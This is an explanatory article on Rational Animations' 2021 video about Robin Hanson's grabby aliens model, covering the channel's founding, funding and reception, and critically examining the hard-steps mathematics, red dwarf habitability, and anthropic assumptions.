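# Rational Animations' video on Robin Hanson's grabby aliens model

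## The video, its makers and its audience

"Humanity was born way ahead of its time. The reason is grabby aliens" is an animated YouTube video that the channel Rational Animations published on 22 September 2021. It explains a model of how intelligent life spreads through the universe. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and three co-authors released the model in February 2021 in the paper *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. The Alignment Forum's *Grabby Aliens* lists the co-authors as Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson. A sequel on the same channel covers the model's numbers and predictions.

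The model builds on two older ideas. The Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is the mismatch between the enormous number of stars around which life might have started and the lack of any sign of aliens. The Great Filter is Hanson's 1996 term for whatever apparently stops dead matter, almost every time, from becoming a civilization that spreads through space. Nobody knows whether humanity has already passed the hardest part of the filter.

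In outline, the video argues that life has to get through several very unlikely stages before it produces a civilization, and that some planets may stay habitable for trillions of years, far longer than Earth. Most civilizations should therefore appear long after ours, so humanity looks suspiciously early. Hanson calls civilizations "grabby" if they expand at a fraction of the speed of light, visibly change the space they take, and last. If some civilizations become grabby, they soon fill the universe, and no new civilization can arise on a planet that is already taken. Any civilization that arises on its own must then arise early, so humanity's early arrival is no longer surprising.

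### A writer and an animator

Emanuele Ascani, who posts online as "Writer", wrote the script. In *Rational Animations is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit*, a later notice seeking board members, he names himself and his partner, Michela Biancini, as the channel's co-founders. They started in February 2021, with Biancini animating and Ascani doing everything else, at first including the narration.

The YouTube account dates from 2011. When Ascani announced the new channel on the Effective Altruism Forum in spring 2021, the account still held videos from his teens, including one of an artificial neuron he had built at 17 from Minecraft circuitry. One reader suggested that the Minecraft videos looked confusing and unprofessional next to the animated ones. Ascani partly agreed but defended the neuron at some length. He also mentioned that most of his viewers at that point had found the channel through the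 old videos.

Ascani wanted to bring the ideas of two overlapping communities to a wider public. Rationalists, whose main meeting place is the forum LessWrong, study how human reasoning goes wrong and how to improve it. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Ascani had read and posted in both communities for a few years. He planned to animate some of their best essays, write scripts of his own and, if the channel did well, run fundraisers for charities.

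He was wary of sending the public to LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum. Under the heading "Eternal Septembers", an old internet phrase for an influx of newcomers that overwhelms a community's habits, he promised never to urge viewers to join either forum. He would credit authors and link to an article he had adapted, but if the channel became big he would stop posting direct links to the forums altogether. This had the side effect of making the channel's influence harder to trace, since viewers won over by a video would often have had no link to click.

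The announcement got a lukewarm reception, and Ascani asked in the comments why people were downvoting him. He described the first three animated videos, on Bitcoin, the halo effect and the planning fallacy, as trials. One commenter worried that rationality makes enemies and that effective altruism would suffer by association. Another wanted rigorous arguments in every video and advised him to show each script to people inside and outside the two communities first, because a bad first impression on the public is hard to undo.

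In April 2021 the channel received a grant from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that build up the effective altruism community. The grant, whose size Ascani did not state, was to cover equipment, six months of the animator's salary, a new narrator and possibly some advertising. Six months from April runs to about October, so the grant probably helped to pay for the grabby aliens video.

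### Later grants

The larger sums came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that directs much of the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In November 2021 it recommended two grants to Rational Animations totaling $285,000, and in May 2023 it added $1,000,000.

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, list different amounts for the 2024 award. Open Philanthropy lists €2,740,000 (about $2,980,355) over two years. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations* (2024) lists a February 2024 award for the same purpose and period, but the amount is €1,370,000 (about $1,495,355), exactly half in euros. Good Ventures notes that the amount changed in January 2025, and Open Philanthropy was already showing the larger sum in May 2024, so €2,740,000 was the original award and €1,370,000 is what remained after the change. Neither organisation explains the cut.

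The November 2021 grants came about two months after the video. Open Philanthropy had sought applications from outreach projects that might draw people into work on global catastrophic risks, and it paid for animation about "AI and AI risk", rationality, effective altruism and transformative technology. Nothing in its account of the grants suggests that they were a reward for the video, and the account does not mention aliens.

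With this money the two-person project became a studio. By April 2025 its channel description, as reproduced in vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), listed about 40 artists, writers and "tech dorks" and a particular focus on AI safety. Most of the videos on Writer's list of releases for 2024 and 2025 are about AI. The US tax authority recognised the organisation as a nonprofit in October 2024. In the notice for board members, Ascani acknowledges that all three directors were employees and two of them were a couple, so nobody independent could decide on their pay.

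### Views and reactions

The video had over 1.3 million views by spring 2023, about a year and a half after its release, according to *Grabby Aliens* (Caldwell, 2023), an entry in the online encyclopedia Know Your Meme. Two better-known science channels also made videos about the model. PBS Space Time published its video on 9 November 2022 and passed 1.3 million views in five months. Kurzgesagt followed on 11 April 2023 and had over 5.2 million views by 4 May, when the entry was last revised. Caldwell credits these two channels with making the theory widely known. Rational Animations had published its video more than a year before either of them, about seven months after it started making animated videos.

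The channel has grown a good deal since the 1.3 million figure. It had over 150,000 subscribers around June 2023, according to a commenter on *Rational Animations is looking for an AI safety scriptwriter* who had assigned many of its videos in a class on the psychology of effective altruism. On 21 April 2025 vidIQ counted 351,000 subscribers and 22.9 million views. On 17 August 2026 OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis* listed 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million views. These totals are a poor guide to any single video. The channel's most-viewed item, with 5.5 million of the 34.2 million views, is still a clip of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules, which Ascani uploaded before the relaunch.

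The video's views first began to climb after Hanson endorsed it on Twitter. Ascani thanked him in the LessWrong comments, saying the views had "snowballed" from there, and reported on the other forum that YouTube's recommendations were now bringing people in. The video set a new record for the relaunched channel.

LessWrong's moderators put the script on the site's curated list of posts, which they recommend to all readers. The moderator who wrote the note called it "by far your most useful video" and said he had wanted to understand Hanson's model for weeks but kept giving up on the blog posts. Another viewer liked the cute dog aliens and found the video new and specific enough to be interesting without being too much for an evening after work. A third praised the balance between nuance and shareability and admitted to not having read the paper. Ascani had asked what made this video more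 popular than his others, and the answers suggest that people had heard of the model and wanted somebody to explain it. When somebody later asked Ascani for his favourites, this video was one of two explainers he named.

The most critical assessment came in LessWrong's retrospective review of 2021, in which users vote on the best posts of the year. The reviewer called the video "lovely and well-crafted" but voted against honouring it because it is faithful to a paper the reviewer considered deeply flawed. The reviewer objected that the paper treats humanity as a random pick from all the civilizations that will ever exist, and that the video repeats this assumption without criticism. This is a fair description of the script. Ascani warns viewers that life may be impossible around long-lived stars and that the number of unlikely stages is uncertain, but he never asks whether humanity can count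 as a random pick.

### What the channel's money bought

In September 2025 two writers on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to put numbers on the value of channels like this one. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, took their model from GiveWell, an organisation that compares charities by the good they do per dollar. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

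views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The three Q's are judgements. Qa rates the audience. A random member of the human race counts as 1, and people with more influence, talent or money count for more. Qf rates how well a video gets an important message across, on a scale where the average video by Robert Miles, probably the best-known YouTuber on AI safety, scores 1. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches the one the evaluator wants people to hear. Dividing the total by the cost of the channel gives a score per dollar.

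Marcus Abramovitch, who did most of the calculations, took Rational Animations' view counts from YouTube and assumed that people watch a third of a video on average. His script collected every video on a channel, so unless he removed the old Game of Life clip by hand, the studio got credit for millions of views that its grants had not paid for.

Abramovitch first estimated the channel's costs from public records. He found $2.785 million from Open Philanthropy, which is within about $5,000 of the total for the three rounds, counting the 2024 award at its reduced size. He added $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that has since collapsed, and about a tenth more for donors he had missed. Rational Animations then told him that it had received and spent more, $4,395,132 in all. By his estimate, that was more than all the other channels in the comparison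 had spent together, and Rational Animations ranked eighth.

Michaël Trazzi, whose own work had scored badly, objected to the ranking. He runs a podcast and a TikTok account on AI safety. Rational Animations had the most views on the list and, in his opinion, some of the best production, yet Abramovitch had given its audience a weight of 4 and Miles's a weight of 12. Trazzi thought this gap was too large. He argued that people think of Miles first because Miles started earliest and shows his face on camera.

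Abramovitch replied that he had asked about fifty people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and all of them had named Miles first. Three had told him that they worked in the field because of Miles's videos. He thought that 12 was, if anything, too low. But he had found nearly all the people he asked at gatherings around San Francisco, and he acknowledged that this biased the sample towards AI safety circles. His survey is good evidence that Miles is famous among people who already care about AI safety, but much weaker evidence about the average viewer of either channel.

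The quarrel has only a limited effect on the ranking, because Rational Animations is near the bottom with or without the weights. Abramovitch pointed out that it also comes eighth without any quality weights, because it spent so much. Michael Dickens, another commenter, ranked ten channels by views per dollar, leaving out both the weights and the minutes, and it came ninth. A higher audience weight might lift it a few places.

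The inputs for other channels are a bigger problem. Miles commented that the study had overstated his funding about threefold and left out most of his viewing time, so his score should be at least twelve times higher. Trazzi found a tenfold error in his own TikTok figures. With corrections this large still coming in, the exact ranking of the channels is unreliable. The finding that Rational Animations is expensive per minute watched is more reliable, since the studio supplied the cost itself.

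In a follow-up, *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi argued that minutes watched are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. He cited Siliconversations, a small channel that spent an entire video urging viewers to email their political representatives. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. A Rational Animations video made with ControlAI, the group behind the emailing tool, had 1.4 million views but, from what Trazzi had heard from both organisations, produced far fewer emails. He acknowledged that some videos may be the first step in a career change that takes years, which counting emails would miss.

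None of this is specific to the grabby aliens video. The study scored whole channels on how well they spread concern about AI, which is hardly the aim of a video about the distribution of civilizations in space. The public figures also don't show who watched it. OutlierKit's page on the channel describes its audience as 85 per cent male, mostly under 35 and highly educated, but software inferred this from titles, descriptions and the other channels that viewers watch, without access to YouTube's own audience data. The same page values the entire channel at under $10,000.

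It is equally unclear what viewers understood, and nobody seems to have tested whether the video changed anyone's mind. The closest evidence is the comments under the script, which come from people who cared enough to write one. Several thanked Ascani because they finally understood the gist of the argument. Others were confused. One could not see how civilizations that do not exist yet could have any bearing on why humans are here now. Another asked why the time left before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable should indicate anything about how hard it was for life to evolve.

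## Hard steps and the claim that humanity is early

The commenter's question about the Sun concerns the least intuitive part of the video's argument. The answer comes from a model that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983, which the first half of the video depends on.

### Carter's model

Humans appeared when Earth was about 5 billion years old, and the Sun will burn steadily for a total of about 10 billion years. Carter was struck that these figures are within a factor of two of each other, since he could see no connection between the pace of evolution and the life of a star. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) retrace his reasoning in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. If intelligent life typically needed much less time than the Sun provides, we should have appeared when Earth was much younger. If it typically needed about the same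 time, that would be a fluke. Carter concluded that it typically needs far longer, so it never evolves on nearly all planets, and where it does, it tends to appear late in the time available.

He attributed this to hard steps, stages that life must pass through but that would on average take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The video's examples include the first self-replicating molecules and the move from simple to complex cells. Easy steps are almost certain to happen, so they hardly affect the odds.

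Suppose that a step takes 100 billion years on average and that a planet stays habitable for 5 billion. The chance of passing the step in time is about 5 per cent, and a planet that lasts twice as long has about twice the chance. If there are two such steps, doubling the window doubles the chance for each of them, so the chance of finishing both goes up fourfold. For n hard steps with average waits a₁ to aₙ, the chance of finishing within time T is roughly

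Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

where the n! comes in because the steps have to happen in order. The waits and the n! are fixed, so the chance grows as Tⁿ. With n = 6, a window ten times longer makes success 10⁶, or a million, times likelier. Almost all of the argument's force comes from this.

The video compares planets to the cells of a body. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out that researchers have used the mathematics of hard steps to describe cancer since 1953. A cell typically needs six or seven mutations to become cancerous, and in any given cell these would typically take much longer than a lifetime. But a person has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40 per cent of people develop cancer. The analogy is good but limited. Researchers have confirmed the power law in the timing of cancers, of which there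 are a great many, but nobody can do that for civilizations because we know of only one.

### Counting the steps

The video calls the 1.1 billion years left before Earth becomes uninhabitable a potential hard step, but it isn't one, since nothing has to evolve in that time. The period is still evidence of how many hard steps there were because, on planets where all the steps are completed in time, the model predicts that the time left after the last step will be about as long, on average, as the time between steps.

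On planets where life completed six hard steps in the available time, the completion dates are scattered like six points dropped at random on a line. The points divide the line into seven pieces that, averaged over many planets, are equally long. Six of the pieces are the steps and the last is the time left over, so the leftover time is as good a measure of the typical piece as any of the steps. This is true however hard each step is. A step with an average wait of a trillion years stops far more planets than one with an average wait of 100 billion, but within a window of 5 billion years, either is about as likely to happen early as late.

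The commenter imagined a planet around a dim, long-lived star, where life would presumably appear about as fast as it did here and have far more time left afterwards, and asked how the two periods could be related. In Carter's model, life would take longer to appear there if its origin is a hard step. A longer window also includes late successes, so all the intervals, including the time left at the end, get longer on average.

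Hanson and colleagues give Earth a total window of 5.4 billion years. If e hard steps have happened here, they split that window into e + 1 periods, each expected to average 5.4 / (e + 1) billion years. Setting this equal to the 1.1 billion years that remain gives e = 3.9, and setting it equal to the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear gives e = 12.5. They suggest "a middle estimate of at least 6" and treat 3 to 12 as plausible. The video omits "at least" and calls 6 a middle estimate, though it is below 8.2, the average of the two figures.

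However, a single piece gives only a very noisy estimate of the number of hard steps. If there had been only two, life would still have appeared within 0.4 billion years on about one successful planet in seven. If there had been twelve, about one in fifteen would still have had 1.1 billion years left. The 0.4 figure is also uncertain, and the paper's range of 0.2 to 0.8 billion years gives from 26 steps down to about 6.

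Carter first proposed one or two hard steps. He assumed that Earth would stay habitable until the Sun left its stable phase, about 5 billion years from now, and with more steps we would expect humans to have appeared much closer to the end of that period. Later climate models predict that the biosphere, or at least land plants, will die out in 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. This shorter period allows for more steps, and Carter revisited his count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

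One event can count as several hard steps, so n can be high without a long list of separate events. In *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a species that needs the right kind of eye, hand and stomach all at once. If evolution slowly adds to the available versions of each part, the chance of getting the right combination by time t grows as t³, as though there had been three hard steps. The video lists combinations of body parts among its hard steps without explaining this.

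### The chart

To work out how early humanity is, Hanson and colleagues combine the power law with the formation and lifetimes of stars. The video shows their equation briefly and reassures viewers that they needn't understand every term. The relative number of civilizations appearing at date t is

α(t) = q ∫ (t − b)ⁿ⁻¹ ϱ(b) [H(L̄) − H(t − b)] db

Here b is the date a star forms, and ϱ(b) is the rate at which stars suitable for life form at that date. The factor (t − b)ⁿ⁻¹ is the power law again, now used for the chance per year on a planet of age t − b. The bracket keeps only planets still habitable at that age and excludes any that would last longer than the maximum, L̄. The constant q makes the total equal 1.

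The chart shows where today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, ranks among the arrival dates the equation gives. The horizontal axis shows maximum lifetime, and the vertical axis shows the number of hard steps. On the line marked "1%", humanity arrives exactly at the end of the first 1 per cent. To the right of the line, humanity ranks earlier than that.

The video takes two points from the chart. With six steps and a maximum lifetime of 10 billion years, humanity is in roughly the first 10 per cent. This is consistent with the paper's figure of at most 10.6 per cent for that case under all its settings. The chart's settings give about 9 per cent.

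For ten steps and 10 trillion years, the video gives a rank below 10⁻²⁰. This is correct but very cautious, since the equation gives about 10⁻³⁰. The narration then misstates 10⁻²⁰ as one in ten quintillion instead of one in a hundred quintillion.

These numbers require the steps to be extremely hard. The power law holds only while success is unlikely, because a probability can't exceed 1. With six steps, a planet that lasts a thousand times longer than Earth should have 10¹⁸ times Earth's chance, so Earth's chance must have been well below 10⁻¹⁸. This would not trouble Hanson, whom readers of Overcoming Bias quote as writing that in an empty universe the chance of grabby life per planet "must be crazy low". But if the steps are hard for Earth and easy for a planet with trillions of years, the values in the far corner of the chart are exaggerated.

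Calling any of these ranks surprising also relies on the random-pick assumption that the LessWrong reviewer disputed.

### Are there any hard steps?

In a 2025 *Science Advances* paper, Mills and colleagues challenge the premise itself. They examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and humans. Each seems to have happened only once. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion, and Mills and colleagues accept that such even spacing fits the hard-steps model.

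This is probably too large a concession. In Carter's model, the gaps are equal when averaged over many planets, but the gaps on any one planet should be uneven, with a spread nearly as large as the average. Earth's gaps are, if anything, more even than the model predicts.

Their main argument is that an event can look unique without being improbable. One reason is that evidence disappears. The ancestors of algae and plants gained the ability to photosynthesise by taking in bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a one-off, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing only about 100 million years ago. If its three known photosynthetic species had died out in the deep past, we would almost certainly have missed them. Another reason is that the first success may prevent a second. Early photosynthesisers could have outcompeted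 any later rivals, and the oxygen they released destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

Mills and colleagues explain Carter's coincidence by oxygen. The highest permanent settlements suggest that humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere did not reliably hold that much until about 400 million years ago, after 91 per cent of Earth's history, so humans could not have appeared much earlier, however easily they evolve. If the window for humans opened then and will close in 1.1 billion years, we arrived a little over a quarter of the way through it, which does not look like a last-minute success.

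The hard-steps model can account for some of this. Hanson and colleagues allow for fixed delays, which shorten the time available for hard steps and lower the estimate of their number. But a commenter on Hanson's blog asked whether waiting for oxygen is really a delay, since the wait ends only after an organism evolves that makes oxygen at scale. Mills and colleagues similarly accept that if the rise of oxygen was itself a matter of luck, there would still be hard steps, but they would be geological events. They say they have not falsified the model, only offered a testable alternative. If they are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like planets.

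Others still look for bottlenecks. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) discusses the reassessment and proposes two, the genetic code and symbolic language, which are close to Carter's original pair.

Researchers also disagree about whether life on Earth is evidence that life starts easily. Carter held that it is not, since we would find ourselves on a planet with life either way. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) applies the same argument to how early life appeared. According to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), Whitmire objects that one should ask how probable the evidence was before it occurred. He concludes that life on Earth favours an easy origin. An easy origin would remove the 0.4-billion-year figure from the step count and leave only the estimate of 3.9 steps.

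The timing evidence is weak in any case. Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on Intelligent Life in the Universe* (2020) reports that the astronomer David Kipping analysed it that year and got odds of only 3:2 that intelligence rarely emerges. Those odds are far too low to establish six hard steps.

### Can small stars host civilizations?

The right-hand side of the chart represents red dwarfs, the smallest stars, some of which last about two thousand times as long as the Sun. Red dwarfs make up roughly three quarters of the galaxy's stars, according to *Exploration of Exoplanet Atmospheres with the James Webb Space Telescope* (2026). Since the video came out, astronomers have started to get data on their planets.

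The main worry is whether a planet orbiting a red dwarf can keep its atmosphere. The planet has to orbit close to the star to be warm, where it may have received a dose of X-rays and extreme ultraviolet light orders of magnitude higher than Earth's, as *Stellar impact on exoplanetary atmospheric evolution and habitability* (2026) explains. This radiation can strip the atmosphere away. Astronomers call the boundary between planets that keep their atmospheres and planets that lose them the cosmic shoreline.

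The James Webb Space Telescope tests for an atmosphere by measuring how much a system's light drops when a planet passes behind its star. Bare rock radiates its heat straight back from the day side, while an atmosphere can carry some of it to the night side. The results so far overwhelmingly match dark, bare rock, according to *Detecting atmospheres in the presence of stellar contamination* (2026). Most of the planets tested are hotter than Earth, though, and learning that a hot planet is airless tells us little about temperate ones. A 500-hour survey of cooler planets is under way. Its first target, covered in *GJ 3929 b as the First Complete Rocky Worlds DDT Data Set* (2026), was among the least likely on the list to have an atmosphere.

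The evidence for the temperate planets is thin. *Biosignature detectability on transiting habitable worlds with ELT/ANDES* (2026) reviews two planets of the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1. The data on planet d count against a clear, Earth-like atmosphere, but planet e could still have a nitrogen atmosphere.

The most promising case was LHS 1140 b, a planet of 5.6 Earth masses in its star's habitable zone. In July 2026, *Helium escaping from the atmosphere of a nearby rocky exoplanet* (2026) reported a sign of escaping helium during one pass in front of the star, but a second pass in 2025 showed nothing. In August, three papers analyzed Webb telescope observations of four passes, apparently the same four in each, and none found helium. One of them, *No Helium Detected in LHS 1140 b from Four JWST NIRISS/SOSS Transits* (2026), suggests the original signal may be spurious, although an intermittent leak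 remains possible. The planet may still have an atmosphere that does not leak helium.

Hanson and colleagues argued in 2021 that ruling out small stars because their planets differ from Earth assumes that advanced life has to follow Earth's path. If it can arise in many ways, a planet that is bad for one may be fine for another. Their example is ocean worlds, where solar flares or a permanent night side might matter much less. The example is a better response to concerns about flares than to concerns about the loss of air, since a planet stripped to bare rock has no surface ocean either.

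Their stronger reply is that, with six steps, a window a thousand times longer multiplies the chance of advanced life by 10¹⁸, so discarding 99 per cent of red dwarf planets barely changes the result. Virtually all of them would have to be barren to overturn it, and telescope observations of a few dozen cannot establish that.

The idea that red dwarfs are barren has some indirect support. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) notes that under the hard-steps model we should be surprised to orbit a yellow star like the Sun, unless planets that always turn the same face to their star are uninhabitable. Planets in the warm zone of a red dwarf tend to do this. If they are barren, that helps explain why we orbit a yellow star and, in part, why we are early, without any aliens.

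### How early, then?

With the settings used for the chart, the paper's equation places humanity as follows:

| Hard steps | Longest lifetime 10 billion years | 20 billion years | 1 trillion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first 29% | first 19% | first 0.6% |
| 2 | first 20% | first 8% | first 0.006% |
| 3 | first 15% | first 4% | first 0.00006% |
| 6 | first 9% | first 0.5% | under one in a trillion |

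If planets can stay habitable for a trillion years, a single hard step is enough to make us look early. If the limit is 10 billion years, we are in the first 9 per cent of advanced life even with six steps, which is mildly unusual but hardly needs explaining. The paper's abstract is too strong in claiming that more than 99 per cent of advanced life appears after today unless there are fewer than three steps and planets stay habitable for less than 50 billion years. With six steps and a limit of 10 billion years, the paper's own equation gives about 91 per cent.

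Humanity could still be early even if red dwarfs were barren. By the paper's rule of thumb, a star with four fifths of the Sun's mass, too heavy to be a red dwarf, lasts about 20 billion years. If its planets stay habitable for most of that time, then with six hard steps, humanity would still be in the first 0.5 per cent or so.

Removing the hard steps has a larger effect. Suppose that Mills and colleagues are right and that every suitable planet takes about as long as Earth did, 4.6 billion years, to produce a civilization. Civilizations would then appear about 4.6 billion years after their stars formed, and the lifetimes of small stars would hardly matter. About a fifth of suitable stars form before the Sun on the paper's default curve, so humanity would be in roughly the first 20 per cent of civilizations.

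## Grabby civilizations as a deadline for everyone else

If the hard steps are real and small stars can host life, humanity is early by a wide margin. The video explains this early arrival by proposing that most later civilizations will never exist, because other civilizations will have taken their planets first.

### Grabby and quiet civilizations

Hanson and colleagues define a grabby civilization more exactly. It visibly changes the space it takes, expands in every direction at the same speed as all other grabby civilizations, and lasts until another one displaces it. It arises outside the territory of any other grabby civilization, at a rate that follows the power law of the hard steps. A quiet civilization is hard to detect because it stays at home, dies out or leaves no visible mark.

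Humanity is quiet so far. Hanson and colleagues assume that a quiet civilization that becomes grabby does so within 10 million years, which is almost no time on this scale. Other civilizations might still arise inside grabby territory, but they could see that they were inside it, so Hanson and colleagues leave them out of the count. They also reject the "zoo hypothesis", the idea that aliens already control our surroundings and hide this from us.

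### The deadline argument

Spelled out, the video's argument runs as follows:

1. If nobody interfered, almost all civilizations would appear much later than humanity.
2. Some civilizations become grabby.
3. No civilization can arise on its own in space that a grabby one holds.
4. Grabby civilizations will fill nearly all of space long before the small stars burn out.
5. So nearly every civilization that arises on its own does so before space fills up, and 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang is an ordinary date for one.
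6. We should favour hypotheses that make our date ordinary over hypotheses that make it extraordinary.
7. So our early date is evidence that grabby civilizations exist.

Future grabby civilizations only remove late civilizations from the group we compare ourselves with. They don't affect when humans appeared, a point that puzzled one commenter on the script. Premises 1 to 5 imply only that grabby civilizations would make the date when humans appeared unremarkable. With premise 6, that becomes a reason to believe grabby civilizations will exist, and most of the criticism concerns this premise.

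A simplified example shows why most civilizations appear close to the deadline. Suppose that every free planet in the universe is taken on a single date, D, and that with six hard steps the chance that a civilization has appeared by time t grows as t⁶. Of all the civilizations that appear before D, the share that has appeared by time t is then (t/D)⁶. Half of them appear after 0.89 D, the middle half appear between 0.79 D and 0.95 D, and only one in 64 appears in the first half of the available time.

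If humanity is the median arrival, the deadline D is about 15.5 billion years after the Big Bang, or 1.7 billion years from now. If D were a trillion years after the Big Bang, fewer than one civilization in 100 billion would have appeared by today. In this example, the takeover happens all at once, so every newcomer finds an empty sky. Real expansion would take billions of years, and some newcomers would see it approaching.

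### Why expect anyone to expand?

The video gives some reasons unrelated to earliness, including natural selection. If two species eat the same food and only one moves into the empty land between them, that species has more offspring and soon outnumbers the other. After many such episodes, most living things descend from colonizers. Hanson and colleagues add that a local decision to stop rarely halts a spread over very large distances, because others elsewhere continue.

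The video also argues that the technology is plausible. Von Neumann probes are machines that land somewhere, build copies of themselves and send the copies onward. Each ability they need already exists in nature or in human technology. Solar sails, large mirrors pushed by starlight or a laser, could reach a significant fraction of the speed of light.

This is a decent case for expansion, but a weaker one for expansion as fast as the model requires. The video cites estimates of 5 million to a few hundred million years for colonizing the Milky Way. Since the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, even the shortest estimate implies an average speed of about 2 per cent of the speed of light. A probe may travel much faster, but a civilization also has to stop to gather resources and build more probes. Trips between galaxies are longer and involve fewer stops, so the average speed could be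 higher.

### Three numbers

In the sequel, Rational Animations turns the argument into a model with three parameters. The chance that a grabby civilization has appeared in a given region by time t, if nobody else has taken the region, is

(t/k)ⁿ

where k sets how rare such civilizations are and n is roughly the number of hard steps. The third parameter, s, is the speed of expansion.

A simulation of the model places possible origins at random in space, gives each a random date drawn from the power law, and deletes any that fall inside an earlier civilization's territory. The remaining civilizations expand until they meet. One simulation in the sequel starts with a region half a billion light-years across, containing 400 million galaxies, and ends with 87 civilizations, an average of about 4.6 million galaxies each. The earliest civilizations have the largest territories, and the last ones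 fit into the gaps.

Earth's history gives an estimate of 6 for n. There is no need to calculate k, because all the dates in a finished simulation can be rescaled so that a chosen civilization originates 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. Repeating this for every civilization gives a range of answers to any question about timing. This method assumes that humanity is equally likely to hold any place in the order of arrival.

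Humanity may never become grabby, but Hanson and colleagues argue that the date we appeared can still help estimate when grabby civilizations appear. They compare this to standing on a strange planet and judging that you could jump 1.3 metres, when you can jump half a metre on Earth. You could infer that gravity there is about as weak as on Mars, even if you never jump.

### What an empty sky implies about speed

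The estimate of how fast grabby civilizations expand comes from the absence of aliens in the sky. If a grabby civilization arises a billion light-years away, its light reaches Earth after a billion years, ignoring the expansion of the universe. If it expands at half the speed of light, it arrives a billion years after its light does, and anyone here can see it coming in the meantime. At a tenth of the speed of light, that warning lasts 9 billion years, and at nine tenths, only about 110 million.

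Fast civilizations are therefore hard to see from anywhere they have not already taken. With six hard steps and the paper's simplified treatment of cosmic expansion, the share of newcomers that see nobody works out at about s^2.6, with s as a fraction of the speed of light:

| Expansion speed | Newcomers with an empty sky |
|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 0.3% |
| 33% | 6% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 75% | 48% |
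| 90% | 76% |

The sequel's lower limit of a third of the speed of light is thus a judgement about how much bad luck to accept. Hanson and colleagues put the speed above half the speed of light, but even at half, five in six newcomers would see aliens.

The calculation also assumes that there are grabby civilizations to see. If there are none, the sky is certain to be empty. An empty sky therefore lowers the odds that they exist by a factor of about six if they would expand at half the speed of light, and by about two at three quarters. The sequel partly concedes this by saying that viewers who find such speeds unrealistic have a reason to doubt at least some of the model. Alternatively, the aliens may exist but be hard to see, in which case we can learn little about their speed from the empty sky.

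### When would we meet them?

| Prediction | The paper | The sequel |
|---|---|---|
| Space already taken | 40–50% | 30–50% |
| Time until we meet another grabby civilization | 200 million to 2 billion years | 100 million to 10 billion years |
| Galaxies per civilization | 100,000 to 30 million | 1,000 to 1 billion |

The sequel's ranges exclude what it calls extreme cases. With those included, the meeting is 50 million to 50 billion years away. The two sources differ mostly in how much of the spread they report. The paper's range for the meeting matches the middle half of outcomes in two scenarios, one with six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the other with twelve hard steps and expansion at three quarters of the speed of light. The sequel covers most of the width of the paper's curves for several values of n.

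The figure of 40 to 50 per cent is an average over all newcomers, including the many who see aliens, so it is misleading as a description of the present. Newcomers who see an empty sky, as we do, tend to arise early, when less of space is full. If we count only those, the same model with six steps has about 10 per cent of space taken if civilizations expand at half the speed of light, and about 26 per cent at three quarters. The share reaches 45 per cent only if they expand almost as fast as light.

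Humanity is also on the early side in the paper's half-light-speed scenario, where three quarters of grabby civilizations arise more than 15.25 billion years after the Big Bang. According to the appendix, the power law is least accurate when humanity is among the first to arrive.

### Is humanity a random draw?

Steven Byrnes, the LessWrong reviewer who voted against honouring the video, objects to the assumption behind premise 6, that humanity can be treated as a random pick from every civilization in history. He finds the idea that he might have been born in another galaxy about as meaningful as the idea that he might have been a rock.

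A commenter replied that we always have to compare ourselves with some group, even to estimate our chance of dying this year, and offered a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses. Somebody raises three people of one sex in one century and 5,000 of the other sex many centuries later. You are one of them and you are female, but you don't know which sex was in which batch. If everyone bets that their own sex was the large batch, 5,000 win and three lose. Byrnes countered that if somebody told him China has 1.9 billion people rather than 1.4 billion, the fact that he isn't Chinese would be no reason to doubt it.

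The thought experiment does show that reasoning of this kind can work. But the plan produces 5,003 people whichever sex is in the majority, whereas the existence of grabby aliens changes how many civilizations there will ever be. The two standard rules for such reasoning disagree in exactly these cases:

- **The self-sampling assumption** is to reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class. It favours worlds in which observers like you make up a large share of the class.
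- **The self-indication assumption** is to reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who might have existed. It favours worlds that contain many observers like you, however many others there are.

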